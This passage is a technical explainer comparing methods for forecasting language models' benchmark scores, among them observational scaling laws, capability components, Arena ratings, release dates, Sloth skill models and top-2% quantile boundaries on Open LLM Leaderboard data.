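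The result under the "within error" rule is the same for most targets whether the printed errors cover only the new models or both groups. The two arithmetic formulas did at least as well on the new models as on the May holdout, while plain GSM8K and Persian did clearly worse. Chain of thought, self-consistency and word unscrambling are harder to judge. Their errors were larger than in May, but an RMSE estimated from 20 models is itself uncertain by about 16%. If the printed errors cover only the new models, the increases are within chance, though word unscrambling is borderline. If they cover both groups, the increase for word unscrambling is probably too large to be chance.

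### Did the new models do better or worse than forecast?

Ruan and colleagues do not say whether the models scored above or below the forecasts on these seven targets, but the forecasts limit the possibilities for two of them. The formula for three-digit subtraction forecasts 100% for strong models, so any large miss by such a model must be below the forecast. The same is nearly true of two-digit multiplication, where the forecast at 10²⁵ is 99%.

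For the other five targets, the RMSE limits the forecasts' average bias, because the average residual can't be larger than the RMSE. Even if every new model had beaten the plain GSM8K forecast, they would have beaten it by at most 5 points on average, or about 7 if the printed RMSE includes the old models. A consistent bias of that size would still matter on a test where the forecasts are mostly below 40%.

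The one direction that Ruan and colleagues do mention concerns an agent benchmark, where a refitted curve underestimated the strongest models "to some extent".

### Changes to the formulas after May

The September results are for a revised version of the formulas published in May. On 2 July 2024, Ruan and colleagues corrected what they called a minor issue, which changed some numbers slightly, and switched from natural to base-10 logarithms. Because of the switch, the slopes in the two versions look very different until the May slopes are multiplied by 2.303.

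| Target | May slope, converted | Later slope | May constant | Later constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 2.00 | 2.00 | −6.12 | −6.11 |
| Persian question answering | 2.35 | 2.32 | −8.46 | −8.43 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 5.50 | −8.92 | −8.92 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.21 | 2.22 | −4.45 | −4.45 |
| GSM8K, plain | 1.13 | 1.09 | −4.88 | −4.77 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 2.05 | 2.04 | −5.54 | −5.53 |
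| GSM8K, self-consistency | 2.19 | 2.19 | −5.75 | −5.74 |

The correction came three weeks before Meta released Llama 3.1. It changed plain GSM8K most, but the forecast for it at 10²⁵ Llama-2-equivalent operations moved only from 41% to 40%. The Persian forecast at the same point moved from 72% to 70%, partly because of rounding. These changes are much smaller than the forecast errors, so scoring either version gives similar results.

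The later compute plots can mislead anyone trying to reproduce the results, because their axes are labelled as base-10 logarithms but the values must still be natural logarithms. The formulas are the same as in May, and the axes run to 10, which in base 10 would mean 10³¹ operations. For Llama-3.1-405B on word unscrambling, the compute curve forecasts 98% with natural logarithms and 9% with base-10 logarithms.

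The benchmark weights in the paper's main GSM8K figure also do not match the registered ones. For chain of thought, the weights on MMLU and XWinograd are 2.90 and +0.89 in the figure, but 5.03 and −2.39 in the registered formula. The registered table is the one to use, but the mismatch is another reason not to read much into individual weights.

### GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard

Ruan and colleagues also tried the method on three harder benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. They list these results under registered predictions, but they fitted the curves after the new models had come out and chose a separate compute cutoff for each benchmark. The results are therefore weak-to-strong holdouts, which test curves fitted to weaker models on stronger ones, rather than registered predictions.

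They also chose which benchmarks to include. They left out IFEval and MuSR because open models scored too poorly on them, and MMLU-Pro because the ordinary MMLU score would make the forecast trivial. Both reasons are sensible, but these exclusions removed the cases in which the method had the least information to predict from.

| Benchmark | MSE, components | RMSE, components | RMSE, compute | Forecast at 10²⁴ | Forecast at 10²⁵ |
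|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.00083 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 10% | 42% |
| MATH, hardest level | 0.0022 | 4.7 | 11.4 | 7% | 44% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.0015 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 34% | 63% |

The printed cutoffs for GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard are 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. All three are below the usual 84 × 10²¹, yet Ruan and colleagues explain that harder tasks needed a larger cutoff so that enough models in the fit scored above chance. The 10²¹ is almost certainly a misprint for 10²², which would make the cutoff twice the usual one for GPQA, three times for MATH and the same for BIG-Bench Hard.

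These errors look better than those of the registered formulas, but they are small partly because the scores are low. On Ruan and colleagues' normalised scale, the plotted scores stay below 25% on GPQA and below 30% on the hardest MATH problems, so a 5-point miss is relatively large. No model in the test had reached the steep part of either curve, so the forecasts of 42% and 44% at 10²⁵ were still untested.

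BIG-Bench Hard had two registered formulas, one for plain prompting and one for chain of thought. Ruan and colleagues did not report how far off either was on the new models. The registered formula for plain prompting forecasts 25% at 10²⁴, while the new curve gives 34%. The leaderboard may run the benchmark differently, so this gap does not count as a failed forecast, but it shows that a fitted curve applies only to one way of running a test. The two agent formulas also have no reported follow-up, so seven of the eleven registered formulas have a published result.

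### How hard was the test?

Ruan and colleagues evaluated their own forecasts, choosing the new models, running the tests and deciding what counted as "reasonable". They released their code and data, so others can check the work, and they published the plain GSM8K result although it was unflattering. But in May they had set no threshold for success or failure, so no result could have clearly failed by a standard fixed in advance.

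Most of the new models were also closely related to models in the May table. Llama 3.1 follows Llama 3, Qwen2 follows Qwen1.5, Gemma 2 follows Gemma, and Yi-1.5 follows Yi. Jamba, which mixes two kinds of architecture, is the main exception. Prediction errors for models in the same family tend to go in the same direction, so 20 models from eight families provide fewer than 20 independent tests.

That similarity suggests a baseline that Ruan and colleagues did not report. It would forecast that each new model scores the same as the old model with the most similar input scores. If this rule also missed by 6 or 7 points, the sigmoid and its components would have added little. Predicting from training compute is a much easier baseline to beat, because its errors were already large in May.

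In a separate analysis of three emergent tasks, they kept the usual cutoff of 84 × 10²¹ operations for one task and lowered it to 25 × 10²¹ and 8 × 10²¹ for the other two. They also included a reduced-precision version of Llama-3.1-405B and judged the forecasts still reasonable. This supports the idea that the curves extend a long way, but it is weaker evidence than the registered test because they chose each task's cutoff after seeing the results.

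The registered test covers only open base models released in summer 2024, so it leaves out instruction-tuned models, closed models and the reasoning models that followed. The paper's changelog ends with the September 2024 update, and the description of the released code mentions no later round of scoring. Readers would therefore have to run the tests themselves to see how well the same formulas predict Qwen 2.5 or its successors.

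## Which predicts later models best: compute, release date or scores on other benchmarks?

Scores on other benchmarks predict best if someone has already tested the new model on them. For an untested model, the most accurate method so far uses the release date to forecast a general ability score, then converts that into a benchmark score. Starting from training compute instead is less accurate.

Most of the evidence comes from the backtest on 38 open models in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). The registered test of 2024 compared capability components only with compute, while this backtest also includes release dates and ratings from human voters.

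### The models and the benchmarks

The scores come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues had used three of them (GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and the hardest level of MATH) and left out the other three:

- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that software can verify, such as using a keyword a set number of times
- MuSR, which asks for several steps of reasoning about a story
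- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU

An appendix lists 51 models, 38 of them with complete data. They include Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5-72B. The leaderboard ranks only open models, so the backtest used to choose the best method included no closed ones, although the paper went on to forecast their performance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 appear only in the paper's separate data on agents.

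Some of the scores look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 2 score near zero on the hardest MATH problems, even though Qwen2.5-72B was one of the strongest open models of 2024. The marking software probably failed to recognise their answers. Such errors matter in a small dataset. If a curve had forecast 40% for Qwen2.5-72B, that one miss would account for about a fifth of the total squared error in the best result in the first table below.

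### Arena ratings and scaled compute

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that users will prefer model A to model B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that users should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

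Ratings are more practical than PC-1 because closed models have them too and forecasters don't have to run any tests. Ratings also have no upper limit, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models reach the top of the benchmarks it combines. But a rating only has meaning relative to the other models on the site, so a forecast that uses a future rating estimates how well a model would score if it beat today's models by a given margin.

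The compute figures in the backtest are "scaled". Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Its raw compute then overstates how good the model should be. The correction starts from a formula for training loss, the error that pretraining minimises, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

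$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Scaled compute is the smallest value of $6ND$ that would reach the same loss.

The correction halves the compute figure for Llama-3 8B. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. With the published constants, a model with about 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with 3.6 × 10²³. The correction hardly changes Llama-3 70B, which goes from 6.3 to 6.1 × 10²⁴, so the gap in compute between the two models grows from about 9-fold to 17-fold. Neither the raw nor the scaled figures include the compute for training after pretraining or for answering questions.

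### Predicting scores from a known quantity

In the first part of the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues assumed that the forecaster already knows the new model's PC-1, rating, compute or release date. For each of these, they fitted a sigmoid on older models and scored its predictions on all the newer ones. They left the benchmark being predicted out of the calculation of PC-1. The errors are averages over the six benchmarks and the three splits by release date.

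| Predictor | RMSE | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 | 7 points |
| Arena rating | 0.080 | 8 points |
| Scaled compute | 0.102 | 10 points |
| Release date | 0.146 | 15 points |

PC-1 is the best predictor, and it uses one component where Ruan and colleagues used three. Its lead over compute is smaller than in the registered test. The correction for overtraining may explain part of the difference. The models here were also released closer together, so their training recipes probably differ less.

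The Arena rating predicts surprisingly well, given that it only reflects which answers people liked. PC-1's inputs come from the same leaderboard as the target, with the same software and similar kinds of question, so some of its lead may come from what the benchmarks share besides ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that training on the test tasks can make benchmark performance look more predictable. If developers tuned their models for the whole leaderboard, scores on five of its benchmarks would predict the sixth better than they predict performance outside the leaderboard.

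Release date is the worst predictor of the three because developers release weak and strong models at the same time. Meta released Llama 3 8B and 70B on the same day, so a forecast based on date is the same for both, while forecasts based on compute or PC-1 can differ.

### Forecasting from date or compute

The second part of the backtest is closer to real forecasting, in which the new model's rating and benchmark scores are unknown. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods. Two of them fit a sigmoid directly from date or compute to the benchmark score. The other four go through an ability measure $z$, either PC-1 or the Arena rating:

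$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $x$ is the release date or the logarithm of scaled compute, $y$ is the benchmark score, and $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ are fitted constants. The straight line uses only frontier models, which scored at least as high as every model with an earlier date (or less compute). The sigmoid uses all the models, because the relation between ability and score should be the same for weak and strong models.

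The errors in this table cover frontier models only.

| Ability measure in between | From scaled compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method predicts PC-1 from release date and then the score from PC-1, with a typical error of 8 points. The worst predicts Arena rating from compute and then the score from the rating, with a typical error of 20 points. Arena voters favor models that developers have tuned to give helpful, well-presented answers. Pretraining compute doesn't measure that tuning, which may be why the method that combines compute and ratings is so inaccurate.

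These numbers rest on few models, probably a handful per benchmark. If the 38 models had come out in random order of ability, about four would have set a new record on a given benchmark, and only one or two of those would have come after the first quarter of the models, which is used only for fitting. The real number of records is higher because later models tend to be better. Pimpale and colleagues skipped any split that had no frontier model to test, and they warn that the errors are noisy.

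Each number in the table is based on at most 18 combinations of benchmark and split. If each combination counts equally, a single extra miss of about 20 points would explain the difference between 0.082 and 0.095, so the evidence isn't enough to tell whether PC-1 or the Arena rating is the better middle step. The gap between 0.095 and 0.197 is harder to explain by a single miss.

Which models count as frontier models also depends on whether the input is release date or compute. A model can outscore every earlier model without outscoring every model trained with less compute, so the two columns may cover somewhat different models.

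A forecast that the best score will stay the same would be a useful baseline, but it is missing. Over the shortest test windows, it might not be far off, though it would always be too low for a record-setting model. Without knowing its error, readers can't tell how much of the 8-point accuracy comes from the method and how much from the short test window.

### Why release date is the worst direct predictor but the best starting point

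Predicting the scores in the first table requires separating strong models from weak ones of the same age, which release date can't do. In the second table, all the test models are near the top for their age, so the forecast only requires estimating how much the top scores have risen.

At the frontier, a later release date implies both more compute and better training methods. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows tenfold in two and a half years. Compute alone doesn't capture the better training methods, which is why a curve fitted on Llama-2 would have underestimated Llama-3 8B at programming. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* deals with this drift by refitting the compute curve for each period.

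Date alone doesn't beat compute alone, even for frontier models (an error of 0.125 against 0.119). It does better only when it is used to predict an ability measure, which then predicts the benchmark score. This is probably because a direct fit has to estimate a whole sigmoid from the few frontier models, most of which may still be on its flat lower part. With the ability measure, the few frontier models are needed only to fit a straight line from date to ability, and all the other models help to fit the sigmoid from ability to score.

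Among frontier models, both PC-1 and the Arena rating rose almost in a straight line against release date and against compute, with the line explaining at least 91% of the variation in every case. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily together will fit a line well.

The first table gives a rough idea of where the error in the best method comes from. A forecaster who knows a model's PC-1 misses by 6.8 points, and one who has to forecast PC-1 from the date misses by 8.2. If the two tables covered the same models and the errors were independent, the forecast of PC-1 would add about 4.6 points of its own:

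$$\sqrt{0.082^2 - 0.068^2} \approx 0.046$$

The tables don't cover the same models, so comparing them only suggests that, over a few months, most of the error comes from predicting scores from ability. Over a year or more, errors in forecasting ability would probably matter more, because the effect of an error in the line's slope grows with time.

Such a slope can change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A line fitted to the slower group would have fallen 8 points behind after a year, nearly twice the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April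 2024 and puts the acceleration at 90%. The backtest probably understates the risk of relying on release dates, because its short test windows left little time for a change of slope to cause errors.

For their January 2026 forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Arena ratings from release date, then used those ratings to forecast performance. The Arena rating had come second, but they chose it over PC-1 because nearly all frontier models have a public rating, while their benchmark scores are often incomplete and developers no longer publish their compute.

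### Sloth: predicting a large model from a small relative

Release date doesn't reflect a particular developer's plans. A developer who has trained a small model and wants to predict how a larger one would do needs a method that uses size and training data. *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), short for "skills scaling laws", introduces such a method.

Sloth assumes that a few hidden skills determine a model's scores on every benchmark. For a model in family $f$, the level of skill $k$ is

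$$\theta_k = \alpha_{f,k} + \beta_{k1}\log N + \beta_{k2}\log D + \beta_{k3}\log N\,\log D$$

The slopes $\beta$ are the same for all families. The term $\alpha_{f,k}$ measures how efficiently family $f$ turns size and data into skill $k$, and it includes the effects of everything else about the family, such as the quality of its training text. Estimating $\alpha_{f,k}$ takes only one model from the family, whereas fitting a separate compute curve for each family takes several models from each.

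The predicted score on a benchmark then follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(\lambda^{\top}\theta + b)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the score from guessing (0.25 for a test with four options), $\lambda$ holds the benchmark's weight on each skill, and $b$ is a constant. A more flexible version replaces the sigmoid with a small neural network that can learn any rising curve. Because the benchmarks share the skills, Sloth has fewer parameters to estimate than a compute curve with a separate starting level for each family and benchmark. With three skills, 12 benchmarks and 30 families, the sigmoid version has 159 parameters and the compute curve has 396.

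Two models with the same compute can have different skills because size and the amount of training text have separate effects. The fits by Polo and colleagues suggest that the skill they call reasoning depends mostly on the number of parameters and only slightly on the amount of text, while the one they call knowledge depends on both. Another skill applies almost only to IFEval, and instruction tuning raises it a great deal. A single number such as PC-1 therefore probably predicts IFEval less well, and the averages in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues would hide this.

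### Sloth's results on Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Yi-1.5

Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on one model family at a time. They fitted it to the other families plus the test family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of the test family's larger models. Sloth can estimate a family's efficiency from its smallest model, so this is easier than forecasting a family with no models in the fit. When they tested a base family, they left its instruction-tuned version out of the fit, and vice versa. They didn't sort the families by date, so the fit that predicted Llama 3 could include Qwen 2, which came out two months later.

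The table gives mean absolute errors, in points, across the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard for the three newest families. This measure gives less weight to large misses than RMSE does. For normally distributed errors, the RMSE would be about a quarter higher.

| Method | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 | Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compute curve for all families | 10.5 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Compute curve with the family's own starting level | 2.9 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
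| Four components, each predicted from compute | 5.8 | 14.4 | 3.8 |
| Sloth, three skills, no family term | 5.8 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Sloth, three skills | 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

A single compute curve is off by about 10 points for all three new families, the same error that Pimpale and colleagues found for compute in their backtest. Predictions improve a great deal when the scores of one small model from the family are known. For Llama 3, a plain compute curve with a starting level specific to that family is even more accurate than Sloth.

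Sloth outperforms the other methods most clearly on Qwen 2, where the forecast has to cover a 144-fold increase in size, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For Llama 3, the increase is only from 8 to 70 billion. The Llama 3 column also includes only one predicted model, the 70B, while the Qwen 2 column averages three.

The row for Sloth without a family term is the most relevant for predicting models from a completely new developer. Its predictions miss the three families by 6 to 7 points, much less than the single compute curve does. They are much worse for families that specialise in code, missing Code Llama by 14 points and DeepSeek-Coder by 15. Developers spent much of these models' training on programming text, so predictions based on size and data overstate their scores on tests of general knowledge.

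The third row is a poor guide to observational scaling laws as Ruan and colleagues proposed them. Polo and colleagues had to adapt the method because the task here is to predict the new model's scores. Their version fits a straight line from compute to each component, then converts the components back into scores without a sigmoid. The resulting curve is often too flat and predicts scores that are too low for the largest models, as it did for Yi-1.5 on GSM8K and MMLU.

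The Sloth paper also compared Sloth with Ruan and colleagues' method on the task that method was designed for, predicting a new model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. The targets were HumanEval and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, and the test models came from Llama 3 70B. The two methods had similar errors. Sloth's advantage is therefore in forecasting larger models before anyone trains them, and its skills aren't noticeably better than principal components for summarizing an existing model.

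In a harder version of the same test, Polo and colleagues removed the Llama 3 70B models from the fit, predicted the models' skills from size and data, then used those skills to predict their HumanEval scores. They call the accuracy "decent". Like the forecasts that start from release date, this one has two uncertain steps, but it was tested on only one model family.

### Comparisons since 2024

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the original Sloth, revised it in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. Their version treats each model family's efficiency as a random draw from a bell curve, which lets them calculate a prediction interval for an untested model. The formulas registered in 2024 had no such interval.

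When the test families were left out of the fit, the new method's errors were comparable to Sloth's and slightly larger than those of a simpler baseline that uses only family and compute. The data again came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the comparison doesn't cover closed models. Together with the Llama 3 result above, this suggests that most of the gain comes from knowing something about the family, and that the hidden skills add little except when forecasting across a very wide range of sizes.

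Cai and colleagues also argue that the approach of Ruan and colleagues makes weak predictions because it gives each model family and benchmark its own coefficients. This criticism applies to curves that predict from compute, not to the registered formulas.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network trained on versions of open models saved at different points in their training. The network uses a model's accuracy so far and its errors on individual tokens to predict how its accuracy will change as training continues. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a logistic curve, and it also worked on model families that were missing from its training data. These errors are smaller than any in the tables above, but the task is easier in one respect, because the network is given the model's own earlier results. The method is most useful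 to a developer deciding partway through a training run whether to continue.

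## Which benchmarks stayed on their fitted curves as new open models arrived?

Four of the six benchmarks on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard stayed on their curves: BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. Newer models kept scoring above the curve on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set. On IFEval, they scored above the curve in 2024 but not in early 2025.

These results come from Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Sham Kakade, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. The backtest with capability components covered 38 models from the same leaderboard, while Zhang and colleagues used thousands of models and predicted from training compute alone. Their curve estimates a capability boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models at a given level of compute exceed, rather than the score of a typical model.

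### Fitting a curve to the top 2%

Each data point is a post-trained model, meaning one tuned further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Its horizontal position is the pretraining compute of its base model, so all tuned versions of Llama-3 8B share a horizontal position and differ only in score.

Ordinary regression would draw a curve through the middle of these points. Quantile regression draws it so that a chosen share of the points, here 98%, falls below. It does this with a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss:

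$$\rho_\tau(r) = \max\big(\tau r,\ (\tau-1)r\big), \qquad r = y - q$$

Here $y$ is a model's score, $q$ is the curve's height at that model's compute, and $\tau$ is 0.98. A model 10 points above the curve adds 0.098 to the loss, while a model 10 points below adds only 0.002. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the curve until about one model in 50 is above it. Raising it further would add more loss from the 98% of models below than it would remove from the 2% above.

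The single best score at each compute level would be simpler to fit than a top-2% boundary, but it depends on how many models people submitted and on lone outliers, which the boundary mostly ignores. For example, a tuned version of Llama-3.2 1B that its maker named "Benchmaxx" scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, though overfitting to the benchmarks or leaked questions could produce such a gap.

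The curve itself is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, $z = \log_{10} C$:

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z), \qquad \beta \ge 0$$

The curve starts at $y_0$, the score at very low compute, and levels off at $y_0 + L$, which is at most 100%. The constants $a$ and $\beta$ set where the curve rises and how steeply. Because $\beta$ can't be negative, more compute never lowers the boundary.

### Four periods and three tests

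Zhang and colleagues tested each period's boundary against the models of the next period, so their four periods gave three tests. The counts below cover base models with at least ten tuned versions in the period.

| Period | Tuned models | Built on Llama-3 8B | Built on Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2024 | 436 | 167 | none |
| July to September 2024 | 357 | 113 | 14 (4%) |
| October to December 2024 | 786 | 156 | 247 (31%) |
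| January to March 2025 | 1,115 | 197 | 455 (41%) |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is the most important new model family, and it came out just too late for the registered test of 2024. The July to September 2024 data used to fit the boundary included almost no Qwen2.5 models, but nearly a third of the models in the test period were built on them.

### How much does the sigmoid add?

The sigmoid was compared with three other functions. The simplest was a constant, which gives the same score at all levels of compute. A step function gave each range of compute its own constant. The most flexible was an I-spline, which can follow almost any rising curve. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and the three tests. Calibration error is the average absolute coverage error across ranges of compute.

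| Curve | Pinball loss, same period | Pinball loss, next period | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.00535 | 0.00623 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Step function | 0.00401 | 0.00500 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| I-spline | 0.00400 | 0.00492 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00408 | 0.00493 | 0.018 | 0.022 |

The sigmoid's pinball loss on the next period's models was about 21% lower than the constant's, and its calibration error was about 39% lower. The more flexible I-spline did no better than the sigmoid, so the shape of the curve probably isn't what limits the forecasts.

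Even a perfect boundary has a pinball loss above zero, because most tuned models score well below the best ones. If every model scored 25 points below the boundary, the loss would be 0.005, close to the sigmoid's loss. Differences in loss between curves are therefore easier to interpret than the loss values. The sigmoid's loss rose by about a fifth from the period it was fitted on to the next one.

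### Results by benchmark

The next table gives each benchmark's coverage error in percentage points, averaged over the ranges of compute in each test. Negative numbers again mean that too many newer models exceeded the boundary, and +2.0 means that none did. The second column gives a separate estimate of the boundary at 10²⁴ operations, a little more than the compute used to train Llama-3 8B, from a fit that pools the periods.

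| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ | July–Sept 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70% | +1.6 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| GPQA | 42% | +2.0 | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| MuSR | 54% | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | 83% | −4.0 | −1.0 | +1.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | −2.5 | −1.6 | −1.9 |

MATH is the only benchmark with a negative error in all three tests. On average, about 4% of the newer models exceeded its boundary, twice the intended share. In the third test, Qwen2.5 already made up 31% of the models in the period used to fit the boundary. Newer models still exceeded it, so the arrival of Qwen2.5 can't be the whole explanation.

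IFEval drifted less than MATH over the whole period, as Zhang and colleagues say, but it had the larger error in the first test. By early 2025 almost no model exceeded the IFEval boundary, so the evidence that the boundary moved comes mostly from the summer of 2024.

The errors vary with compute. In the first test, 13.5% of the newer models in the top range, above 7 × 10²³ operations, exceeded the IFEval boundary and 10.6% exceeded the MATH boundary. The worst result in any test was for MATH in early 2025, when 17.5% of the models between about 2.9 and 3.7 × 10²³ operations exceeded the boundary. Only 0.5% of the models in that range exceeded the MMLU-Pro boundary, so the range must contain at least about 180 models, too many for the MATH result to be a small-sample fluke. Some of the MATH miss came from a poor fit rather than drift, since 6.5% of models in that range already exceeded the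 curve in the period it was fitted to.

MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks that moved, are also the two on which post-training helps most. Zhang and colleagues compared official base models with the boundary for tuned models and found that the base models were fairly close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Scoring may contribute to this split, because the leaderboard scores the other four benchmarks as multiple-choice questions, using the probability that a model assigns to each option, so the model can't write out its reasoning.

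### How strong is the evidence for the stable four?

Coverage error is good at detecting a boundary that is too low but not one that is too high, because it cannot exceed +2 points. Boundaries 1 point and 20 points above the best model would both get +2.0. The GPQA boundary was above every model in 17 of 18 compute ranges, even in the periods used to fit it.

The fitting method is partly responsible. Zhang and colleagues minimised a smoothed version of the pinball loss, which is easier for a computer to handle:

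$$\ell_\tau(r) = \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1 + e^{\kappa r}\right) + (\tau - 1)\,r, \qquad \kappa = 50$$

Smoothing the corner of the loss at $r = 0$ raises the fitted boundary when scores are close together. The smoothed loss is lowest when the average of $\sigma(50r)$ is 0.02, so if every model at some level of compute had the same score, the boundary would be 7.8 points above it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the boundary would be about 10 points above the average, while the true top-2% line would be about 6 points above. This extra height matters most on a benchmark such as GPQA, where the boundary at 10²⁴ operations is only 17 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

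To test the effect of smoothing, Zhang and colleagues refitted BBH and MATH with different values of $\kappa$ and concluded that performance is stable over a broad range of settings. The pinball loss barely changes, but in the third test the BBH coverage error was 0.01 with $\kappa = 50$ and 0.04 with $\kappa = 200$ or 1,000, which approximate the exact pinball loss more closely. A boundary that is too high can't produce an error above 0.02, so an error of 0.04 means that too many newer models exceeded the boundary. The BBH boundary therefore probably rose a little in early 2025, and the slack in the $\kappa = 50$ fit hid the change.

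BBH still differs from MATH, whose error in the first test was 0.05 with $\kappa = 50$ and 0.06 with $\kappa = 1{,}000$, so no reasonable setting makes MATH look stable. There is no such check for GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR. The best evidence for their stability is that the boundaries fitted on successive periods lie close together when plotted, and that the pinball loss hardly increases from one period to the next. However, this loss only weakly penalises a boundary that is too high.

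### Proteus-2k: models from after the leaderboard closed

The leaderboard stopped in March 2025, just before Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models could be added. To extend the test to the end of 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran the same six benchmarks, using the leaderboard's procedure, on a new collection of models called Proteus-2k. They chose most of the models by number of likes on Hugging Face, the site where developers share open models. They added some recent releases from well-known laboratories by hand, including OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Nvidia's Nemotron models. Popular models are probably stronger than average, which makes this a slightly harder test for the boundary.

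They give the number of new models as about 2,400, but their breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346. Much of that breakdown consists of older bases:

| Base family | On the old leaderboard? | Newly tested models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | yes | 301 |
| Qwen2.5 | yes | 276 |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 188 |
| Gemma 2 | yes | 172 |
| Qwen3 (4B only) | no | 90 |
| Gemma 3 (1B only) | no | 42 |
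| SmolLM3 (3B only) | no | 39 |
| All others | mixed | 238 |

Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3 3B are the only base models from new families with their own entries, and together account for 171 models, about 13% of the total. GPT-OSS has no entry. The test therefore has plenty of evidence about new ways of tuning familiar small models, but much less about new base models, especially large ones.

On five of the six benchmarks, the new models' best scores stayed below the boundary fitted on the leaderboard's last period. One of the five was IFEval, which is consistent with its recovery in early 2025. MATH was again the main exception, and several models from new families scored well above its boundary. The gains came mainly from high-compute models, with little sign of a general rise among models trained with less.

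This evidence is weaker than the leaderboard tests in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues compared the points with the curves on plots and did not report coverage errors. There is therefore no figure for how many models exceeded the MATH boundary or by how much. A top-2% boundary that is above all the new models is also, strictly speaking, a little too high, since about 2% of models should exceed it. This error matters little to a developer who wants to know the best score to hope for, but it can hide a modest improvement from a forecaster trying to detect progress.

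### Did small models improve at mathematics or not?

Zhang and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the Proteus-2k finding. When they modelled the boundary by parameter count instead of compute, the estimated MATH boundary for a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. The compute plots, by contrast, show little gain at the low end.

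The two results use different horizontal axes, training compute and parameter count, and parameter count leaves out the amount of training text. Llama-2 13B used 1.6 × 10²³ operations. A model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, would use about 1.2 × 10²⁴, more than seven times as many. The newsletter AI Snake Oil has described a general trend of developers training smaller models for longer. A modern 13B model therefore appears towards the right of a compute plot but counts as small on a plot of model size.

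The extra text explains only part of the rise, however. MMLU-Pro is a useful comparison:

| Benchmark | 13B boundary, start | 13B boundary, end | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 54% |

On MMLU-Pro, the compute boundary and the size-based estimate give about the same score for a modern 13B model, so moving along an unchanged curve is enough to explain the gain. On MATH, the compute boundary gives 54% and the size-based estimate gives 94%. Some of that gap of about 40 points must be a real shift in what developers can get from the same compute. The pooled compute boundary averages over older and newer models, so it is lower than the current one.

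The 94% is also a fitted value, and it depends on the form of this equation:

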